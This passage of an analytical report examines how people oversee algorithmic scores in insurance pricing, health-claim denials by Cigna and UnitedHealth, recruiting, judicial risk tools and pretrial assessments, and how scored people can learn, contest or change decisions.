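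Actuaries and managers choose which facts the formula uses before a driver applies, and may reduce a multiplier to avoid a sudden price rise for existing customers. The insurer files the formula with the state regulator, which in some states must approve it before use. Employees then generally have to charge the price it produces. An underwriter who is referred a case, such as a house in poor repair, can refuse to insure it or correct the record, but usually can't set an individual price. Underwriters have more freedom in commercial insurance, where they can often add a discount or surcharge for things like the quality of a firm's management.

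In car and home insurance, disputes about fairness are mostly about which facts the formula may use. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines the American argument over credit-based insurance scores. Insurers defended the scores by arguing that they predict claims. Many policymakers also wanted to know why the scores predicted claims, and whether people with poor credit deserved to pay more. One common compromise lets customers ask for an exception if an event such as serious illness, divorce or job loss damaged their credit. This brings individual judgement back into pricing, but only for customers who know they can ask.

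### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews for a range of inexpensive tests and treatments.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna accepts the treatment. It doesn't produce a score, because it doesn't estimate how likely anything is. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds.

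Internal records showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Rejecting a claim in the ordinary way could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so it had found it cheaper to pay. PxDx made rejection cheap. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more rejections and save $2.4 million a year. PxDx did not replace a doctor's careful judgement on claims like these, because no doctor had examined them before either.

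ProPublica's main example is a patient whose $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

The evidence for batch signing is fairly strong. Former Cigna doctors described it independently of the internal records, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to reject claims that Cigna had a right to reject. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody is denied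 care. The reporters could not determine how many claims PxDx approves, so its rejection rate is unknown.

If the former employees are right, these doctors had no other information in front of them that could have contradicted the software. Their review would then not have been meaningful, but it would also not have been a case of automation bias as experimenters define it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). It later argued that the plaintiffs had stated no facts to show an illegal scheme (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

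The judge then narrowed the case, probably in an order of 31 March 2025 that the parties cite in their *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had been used to deny their treatment. This suggests that patients could find such claims hard to bring, because they receive a letter signed by a doctor and may have no way to tell which process produced it.

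Two named plaintiffs remain after the parties agreed to drop a third in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. On 24 August, the parties asked the court for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs hope to represent a wider class of patients. Their central allegation, that Cigna rejected thousands of claims without meaningful medical review, is still unproven.

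### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage patients after they leave hospital. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

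The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the majority's staff, describes a patient admitted to such a facility in June 2019. The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. The Subcommittee did not count how often refusals fell on the predicted day, so this single match could be a coincidence.

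UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. An article in *Becker's* quotes a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, who called nH Predict a guide to the help that patients may need in the facility and at home. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account:

- About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stay. They can extend coverage but cannot refuse it.
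- Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, though the company says that the schedule depends on their own clinical judgement.
- If a coordinator cannot confirm that the patient still needs the facility, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, known as medical directors.
- The doctor decides by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

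Even if this account is accurate and the doctors ignore the prediction entirely, the tool can still affect the outcome through the timing of reviews. A patient with a short predicted stay may have a first review sooner, and more reviews in total, than an identical patient with a longer prediction. If each review had a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who had three reviews would face a risk of about 27 percent.

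The more serious allegation is that managers pressured staff to follow the tool. The Subcommittee relied on reporting by the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth's performance goals for reviewers included keeping closely to the algorithm's recommendations. It warned that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in computer code or official documents.

The lawsuit that the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 may produce better evidence. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise, so the court will not rule on whether each patient needed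 more care.

*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to make coverage decisions, so the order does not confirm the allegations.

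The plaintiffs want damages for overpayment, arguing that customers would have paid less for their plans if they had known that software would replace the promised review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had waited too long. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

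### What the rise in denials can prove

The best-known figures in the dispute come from the Subcommittee, which obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare initially refused *prior authorization*, the approval a patient needs before care begins.

| Year | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital | All three |
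|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care barely changed over the same period, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The rise in the table is therefore specific to care after a hospital stay, but it is much harder to show that nH Predict caused the increase.

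These figures cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending coverage for patients already in a facility. UnitedHealth's position on the role of nH Predict in admissions is not entirely clear. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the Subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the tool determined admissions. But UnitedHealth also said in its court memorandum that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

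Denials also rose in settings where UnitedHealth says nH Predict is not used. The company stated under oath that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Based on the request numbers the Subcommittee published, UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and these two types of facility accounted for about 40 percent of the increase. Something other than nH Predict must have caused that part of the increase, and it may have contributed to the rest.

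The Subcommittee and UnitedHealth also disagree about when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The Subcommittee describes 2022 as the first full year, which fits the timing of the steep rise. UnitedHealth says the work began in July 2019. If so, the tool was in use for about two years before the largest increases.

Humana's records show that insurers can push reviewers towards denial without an algorithm. After training sessions that stressed the cost of long-term acute care hospitals, its denial rate for them rose by 54 percent, from 40 percent in 2020 to about 61 percent in 2022. The Subcommittee found no clear evidence of how far Humana used automation. The comparison with 2020 exaggerates the increase because Humana had relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, and its denial rate had been 57 percent in 2019.

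Investigations like these can establish that a practice existed, what managers knew about it and what they hoped to save. They are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is or what effect it had. Reporters and lawyers look for cases that went wrong, and nobody has a comparison group of similar patients whose reviewers worked without the tool.

### Software that can only approve

All three insurers told the Subcommittee that their software could approve requests automatically, but that only a person could refuse one. But when UnitedHealthcare tested such a model in early 2021, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase in refusals to evidence against approval that the original review had missed.

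The minutes record only time and denials, so they cannot show whether the decisions improved. The reviewers may have become more accurate, or they may have treated the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. A field experiment could distinguish between the two by giving claims reviewers the same files with and without the software's result and asking independent doctors to judge their decisions.

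Reviewers at CVS could see the predictive tools' results in the file, although the company says it did not direct them to read those notes. One CVS manager wanted fewer unnecessary referrals to doctors, and the Subcommittee read a senior colleague's reply as linking the success of this plan to how often the doctors denied requests. If the software removes the requests that are easy to approve, the doctors' denial rate will rise even if their judgement stays the same. But a doctor who knows that managers expect a high denial rate also has a reason to deny more requests.

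CVS also had to choose a cut-off for automatic approval. It tested two versions of a model on past requests for inpatient care, one designed to maximise savings and the other to maximise approvals. The first approved 1.5 percent of requests that CVS staff thought it should have refused, and the second approved 2.1 percent. For Medicare Advantage patients, the first version would have saved about $3.6 million overall and the second would have lost more than $400,000. These calculations included what mistaken approvals would cost CVS, but not the harm to patients who wait longer for care or whom a reviewer wrongly refuses. CVS did not introduce the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

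### How often patients appeal and win

Few patients challenge a denial, though the share varies widely with the kind of insurance and the kind of decision.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance claims, 2021 | about 0.2% | – |
| PxDx rejections, Cigna's estimate | 5% | – |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2022 | under 10% | the vast majority |
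| Cigna's Medicare Advantage prior authorization | about 20% | about 80% |

The first row comes from federal data on more than 49 million denials, which Rogin reported for PBS News Hour. The figures for all Medicare Advantage plans come from the Subcommittee, and those for Cigna's plans come from a House committee chair's letter, which ProPublica reported in May 2023.

When 80 percent of appeals succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong can be much lower than 80 percent, or higher. Suppose Cigna issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them and 160 appeals succeed. The share of wrong denials is then 16 percent if the other 800 were all correct and 96 percent if they were all wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range because they don't show whether those 800 denials were correct, much as bail records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved. Patients and their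 doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would put the true rate well below 80 percent. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or pay a bill of a few hundred dollars instead.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent records that were missing before. To measure the error rate properly, an insurer or regulator would have to draw a random sample of all denials and have independent doctors review them.

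In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal, so that the company could act on those cases earlier. This might prevent some wrongful denials, but it could also mean that patients who are likely to appeal get more careful decisions than those who are not.

### Rules on who must decide

The simplest legal response is to require a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, and any tool involved must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. However, the law sets no minimum time for a review. State laws of this kind may also have little effect on Medicare Advantage, since the Medicare Act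 overrode most of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth.

Cigna's system shows that requiring a clinician's signature does not guarantee a careful review. Some states also set standards for the review itself. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland requires doctors who review claims for certain employer plans to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's output would have difficulty meeting that standard.

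In February 2024, the federal agency in charge of Medicare Advantage advised insurers that they may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but must base the coverage decision on the patient's individual circumstances. The Subcommittee objected that the agency had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing that decision. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that their internal committees write rules to protect reviewers from undue influence.

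Insurance regulators have also issued guidance that covers both pricing and claims. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin asking insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI. Its controls should reflect the possible harm to consumers and how far people take part in the final decision. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, called in an August 2025 opinion for human oversight throughout a system's life, in proportion to its risks. Oversight of this kind suits pricing, where checking the design of the formula matters more than having an employee confirm each premium.

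Regulators could also check how long claims reviewers spend on each case. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, so an insurer may already have the records a regulator would need.

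## Interviews with professionals who work with scores

Court and company records show what people decided, but rarely who influenced the case beforehand. Researchers can find out by interviewing professionals or watching them work. For example, a recruiter can explain who wrote the criteria for a job, and an officer can admit to changing an answer on a form, neither of which would appear in a count of overrides.

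Professionals' accounts of their own independence are less reliable, partly because they may not notice what influences them. Some participants in Wilson's hiring experiment called the advice unimportant but changed their choices a great deal. Professionals also have a reason to appear in control, because their employer or the law may expect a person to make the decision. They are easier to believe when they admit that they don't check the software's work, because the admission reflects badly on them.

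### Recruiters who say they have the final word

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text). Some companies use it to screen or rate applicants. More often, recruiters use it to write job descriptions, interview questions and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking candidates), or to summarise CVs and interviews.

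The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said that his company did not use AI for any real decisions, but he also described using it to prepare for them. Google's Gemini transcribes his team's conversation with the hiring manager, picks out the themes, and turns them into interview questions and a rubric. The team changes little in the result. Once, his staff used a rubric without reviewing it properly. The seventh item did not belong there, the interviewers had apparently asked nothing about it, and the candidates ended up inappropriately ranked.

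Suppose one candidate gets 9 points on the criteria that matter to the manager and another gets 7. If the first then gets 2 points on an irrelevant item and the second gets 5, the second candidate wins by 12 to 11. The interviewers award every point themselves and have no recommendation to follow or override.

A senior recruiter at another company uses an AI agent that screens applicants by itself. She said she could "almost blindly" send the 15 percent it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to do. Her instructions do give her some influence, but being responsible for the result doesn't give her control over it. She also can't know whether the agent follows her instructions well unless she looks at applicants it turned down.

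A third recruiter has an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said people very rarely read it. If the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager will probably never know.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. Their interviews are good evidence that it prepares much of the material recruiters use, but do not show that it changes who gets the job, because a recruiter might have written the same rubric without it. Even before AI, recruiters did not fully control the criteria, since the hiring manager typically defines the job. An employer could measure the effect by randomly assigning vacancies to rubrics written by AI or by staff and comparing the shortlists.

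The study also cannot show how common these practices are. The researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. They found the other three participants through acquaintances and referrals. They accepted only people who already used generative AI in hiring. Three of the 22 participants withheld details of their work because of company policy.

### Pressure to use AI, and the time it saves

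Many of the recruiters had little choice about using AI. One said her company was asking staff to use it. Another company had made AI use a corporate goal for the next year, and its managers told employees to look for ways to use it more.

AI makes it easy to apply for many jobs, which adds to the pressure on recruiters. They receive more applications from unqualified people and turn to AI to filter them. Applicants also use AI to match their CVs to the job description. Some recruiters have come to distrust CVs that fit perfectly, and one treated words in bold type as a warning sign.

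Several recruiters therefore relied more on gut instinct, or on whether someone seemed to fit the company's culture. They are using their own judgement again, but it may be poor. Bold type is probably a weak guide to how well someone will do the job, and one recruiter acknowledged that judging by feel leaves a lot of room for bias.

Surati and colleagues conclude that the efficiency gains were marginal. One recruiter said that AI could save 60 percent of the working day, but others lost time rewriting instructions, repeating searches by hand or checking whether applicants were real people.

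The researchers also conclude that AI did not lead to better hires, but their evidence is weak. Most of the remarks they quote about placements and staff turnover come from one recruiter, and the researchers had no company data to check those remarks against. Jabarian and Henkel measured retention and found better results with AI interviews, but they studied a different use of AI, so both findings can be right.

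### Signs of lost skill

Some of the recruiters described the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. One, a year into the job, was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she worried that she would one day be unable to work without it. Another read out AI-written screening questions about technologies she did not understand. She compared this to reading from a prompter and said she would know far more if someone had trained her.

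Surati and colleagues found the problem was worst among junior recruiters. The recruiter with one year's experience could think of no task that AI should not do, whereas two colleagues with more than a decade ruled it out for screening or interviews. But someone so new to the work may never have had the skill. Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice by hand would help experienced staff keep their skills, while beginners first need someone to teach them.

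Some recruiters also learned from AI. One used ChatGPT to write complicated spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and she can now write some herself.

All of this is self-reported. The interviewers worded their question about lost skill so that admitting to it would seem normal. This probably made people more candid, but it may also have encouraged them to agree. A stronger study would have recruiters assess applications without AI when they start using it and again a year later, and compare their results with those of recruiters who never used it. The comparison matters most for beginners, who could improve over the year and still fall behind colleagues who had practised without it.

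### Judges who ignore a score or hide behind it

Fieldwork has found less deference to scores in the courts than recruiters' accounts suggest there is in hiring. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, began studying three criminal courts in the United States and one in France in 2015. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools their courts had adopted. Many people who worked in the courts doubted the tools' reliability because some came from for-profit companies.

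Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, combined fieldwork in a criminal court and a large police department. In both places, they saw people resist through *foot-dragging* (complying slowly or half-heartedly) and *data obfuscation* (making the data in a system less usable). They attribute this resistance to fear of losing professional skill and of closer monitoring by managers.

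For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the risk scores. For defendants at low or high risk, the form now shows only "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report before sentencing.

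Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. One judge did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to ask. Others had fixed habits about when to order reports, or found the reports unhelpful. One refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks to wait for a report just because a computer program had suggested ordering one.

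Pruss argues that how the courts were organised explains this better than distrust or fear. Most of the judges wanted more data, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools. Only 17 percent of the judges she approached agreed to take part, and she has campaigned against such technology. But the commission's own figures support her main finding, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

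She describes the judges' behaviour as algorithm aversion, but the term fits poorly. Many of these judges had never noticed the advice, and the advice was about whether to order a report rather than what sentence to give.

Nine of the judges said that judges do not like being told what to do, but did not think this applied to themselves. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. Angelova's results for bail judges are a reason to treat such confidence with caution.

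In the related field of sentencing, *Judging Risk* reports a survey of judges in Virginia. One judge said they paid very little attention to the risk worksheets and did not visit psychics either. A strong majority accepted that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge without those alternatives may agree that an offender is low-risk and still have nowhere else to send them. This may be one reason Virginia's tool changed sentences less than its designers hoped.

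Other judges use scores selectively. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. One judge said that when a score is high, he looks for the reason and decides whether he agrees, but that when he is in a hurry, he goes straight to the number. The same judge may therefore exercise judgement in one case and defer to the score in the next, depending on how much time he has.

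Another judge admitted that he sometimes cites the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes, such as setting bond for someone the victim wants locked up. This directly supports Albright's theory that a recommendation protects judges from blame. This judge used the score to justify leniency, whereas Esthappan argues that judges invoke scores to justify punitive decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges would say they were ruling "despite" the score and briefly explain why they departed from it.

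Esthappan could sometimes compare what a judge said in an interview with what she did in court. One judge complained that the tool did not account for guns with extended magazines, which hold more ammunition. Months later, Esthappan watched her hear the case of a man charged with using one. His lawyer argued for release because of his low score, but the judge interrupted and ordered detention because of the weapon. She relied on a fact that the tool left out, but a single case cannot show whether that fact helps predict what a defendant will do.

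Esthappan also cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores and 79 percent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow recommendations based on scores they doubt, while others may reach the same decision for their own reasons.

### Officers who change the score first

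The data behind a score also depends on the people who record it. Brayne studied the Los Angeles police from 2013 to 2018 through interviews, observation and rides in patrol cars, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). She saw an officer type in his location by hand so that the car's automatic tracker would not record it, The Intercept (2021) reports. He explained that the police union opposed tracking. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, officers also complained that the department's data systems either ignored or merely repeated what they knew from the street.

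In pretrial work, officers can change the score itself. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, mostly in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail and enter the answers into a risk tool, which recommends release or detention. An officer who disagrees can formally override the recommendation by writing a short explanation for the court. Under state guidelines, officers should not do this in more than 15 percent of cases.

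Officers have ways around the limit. Some write comments that point the judge towards a different decision, without recording an override. One officer described changing the answers on employment and drug use, when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer sometimes kept the new answers if they seemed legitimate. The loan officers in Berg's study had a similar incentive.

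Suppose an officer handles 100 cases, formally overrides the tool in 10, reverses its recommendation in another 8 by changing an answer, and writes persuasive comments in another 12. The recorded override rate is 10 percent, well within the limit, although the officer has tried to influence 30 cases. A judge who follows the 8 altered recommendations will appear to agree with the tool, even though the officer's changes produced those recommendations.

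Scores can also differ between officers who are not trying to manipulate them. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including informal jobs. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but does not say how far back officers should look.

The officers overrode the tool for various reasons. One recommended detention for homeless people who used heroin daily because she feared they would die if released, a risk the tool does not predict. Others worried about blame. One officer never recommended bond for people charged with rape, whatever the tool advised, and preferred to let the judge overrule that recommendation. Another agency prints a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation is automatic and does not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

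Together with Esthappan's interviews, this suggests a gap in responsibility. A judge can attribute a decision to the recommendation, while the agency that supplied it can attribute the recommendation to the software or leave the decision to the judge. This makes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition harder to meet.

Some defendants never receive a score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that a defendant had declined the interview to avoid having to arrange it. A public defender told Riley that a note saying a client was uncooperative then counts against the client in court. This evidence is second-hand, but comparing refusal rates between jails, or between shifts in the same jail, could test the officers' suspicion.

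Riley did not measure how often these things happen, so the interviews show how officers can influence a score but not the total effect. Virginia could learn more by logging every change an officer makes to an answer before submitting the form. Kentucky has removed some of these opportunities by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres, without an interview. Officers there still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can choose what to emphasise when they want a judge to depart from the score.

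## What people who are scored can learn, contest and change

Debates about human oversight usually concentrate on the official who uses a score. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this puts the wrong person at the centre, and that it also matters whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The passage is short, in a paper mainly about large life choices, and Ji has no data on how much room people have. But the criticism fits much of the research on judges, recruiters and loan officers, which measures how well they decide and rarely covers what the defendant or applicant could do about the decision.

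One reply is that decisions made without a score were often no easier to contest. A recruiter who rejects a CV on instinct may not know the real reason. BankersOnline's *Selecting Reasons For Adverse Action*, an undated guide for American lenders, says that loan officers sometimes just "know" that an applicant is a bad risk, and must think harder to work out why. The clerk who writes the refusal letter may know even less about the reason than the loan officer does.

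One trade article is weak support, but the reply is partly persuasive. Anyone with access to a scoring formula can change one fact and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a loan officer's impression. But an applicant without that access can't run this test, and a loan officer can at least listen to an explanation. Whether a score is easier to contest than a loan officer's judgement therefore depends heavily on what the lender discloses.

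### Learning the reasons

American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant why in an *adverse-action notice*. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that under the federal rule, Regulation B, lenders cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They must give the principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The circular describes the notices as a way for people to improve their credit or correct mistakes.

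In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB also told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving reasons for an adverse decision. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement to give specific reasons comes from the law and Regulation B.

Lenders do not have to explain in these notices how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and the applicant may not learn how long would have been enough.

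In Europe, a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month led to a stronger right. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed that her credit was very good.

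An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, and its decision became final. The company provided nothing more, yet the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had complied.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step counts as an explanation, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

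CK's case also shows that people may understand an explanation without being able to check it. "Equal weighting" is clear, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor and a list of scores from the months around her assessment, so that she could check its explanation. The Court of Justice did not require that much disclosure. If a company claims secrecy, a regulator or court must check the explanation, which can be slow. CK was still trying to enforce the 2019 decision more than five years later.

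### Correcting the record

Someone who knows the reasons for a refusal may find that the data is wrong. For its 2012 report to Congress on the accuracy of credit reports, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their files at the three main credit bureaus. About one in four found an error that could affect their score. About one in five had a file corrected after a dispute, and roughly one in eight had their score change. About one in twenty moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

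These figures are old and come from participants who had help, so they do not show how many people would find and dispute errors on their own. A dispute can correct only the data, so the bureau has nothing to correct if the file is accurate but the formula gives a fact too much weight.

Few American patients appeal a health insurer's refusal, though many who do succeed. It is hard to find comparable figures on how often refused borrowers or job applicants ask for human review.

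### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants usually receive no reasons, and some have gone to court. Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use recruitment software from Workday, and none hired him. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he began to suspect that software was rejecting him when a refusal arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023.

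Mobley's case against Workday now rests on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim. More than 15,000 had done so by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

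In September 2026 the applicants asked the judge to certify a class action. They argued that the expense and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). The judge has not yet decided, although some news reports already call the case a class action.

On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

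- Workday made none of the hiring decisions. Each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000 people.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The court has made no finding on any of this, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group bringing the age claims, its members could still sue individually, which the applicants call unrealistic.

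To belong to the age-discrimination group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but they cannot tell this from a rejection email. Mobley's late-night rejection could have come from an AI ranking, a simple filter for a required qualification or a message that a recruiter had scheduled earlier. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says there have been few such lawsuits, and that experts think this may be because many applicants do not know employers use AI.

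The comparison between the two groups of employers does not rule out the possibility that the software disadvantages older applicants either. Suppose employers using the features reject 98 of every 100 older applicants and the others reject 95. The difference could be serious, but nearly all older applicants in both groups would report being rejected. Detecting it would require data on applicants' ages and results, and Workday says that the data exchanged in the case does not include age.

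Workday also argues that because recruiters and managers make the final decisions, the court can judge the software's role only job by job, which would make a group case very difficult. If the judge agrees, human review, which is meant to protect applicants, will have made it harder for them to challenge the software.

An applicant may not learn whether an employer used AI even after a lawsuit ends. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, describe two recent decisions as showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding that question.

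### Changing the result

*Algorithmic recourse* is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing something within their control. Ji traces the idea to work on *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have to be different for the decision to change. Later researchers asked whether people could realistically make those changes.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 100 points. Ana and Ben, both invented, each have 90.

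| Fact on record | Points | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of credit limits | 10 for 70% or more, 25 for 30–69%, 40 for less | 10 | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 for under 2 years, 20 for 2–6 years, 35 for 7 or more | 35 | 10 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 40 for none, 25 for any | 40 | 25 |
| Time at current address | 5 for under 2 years, 15 for longer | 5 | 15 |
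| Total | | 90 | 90 |

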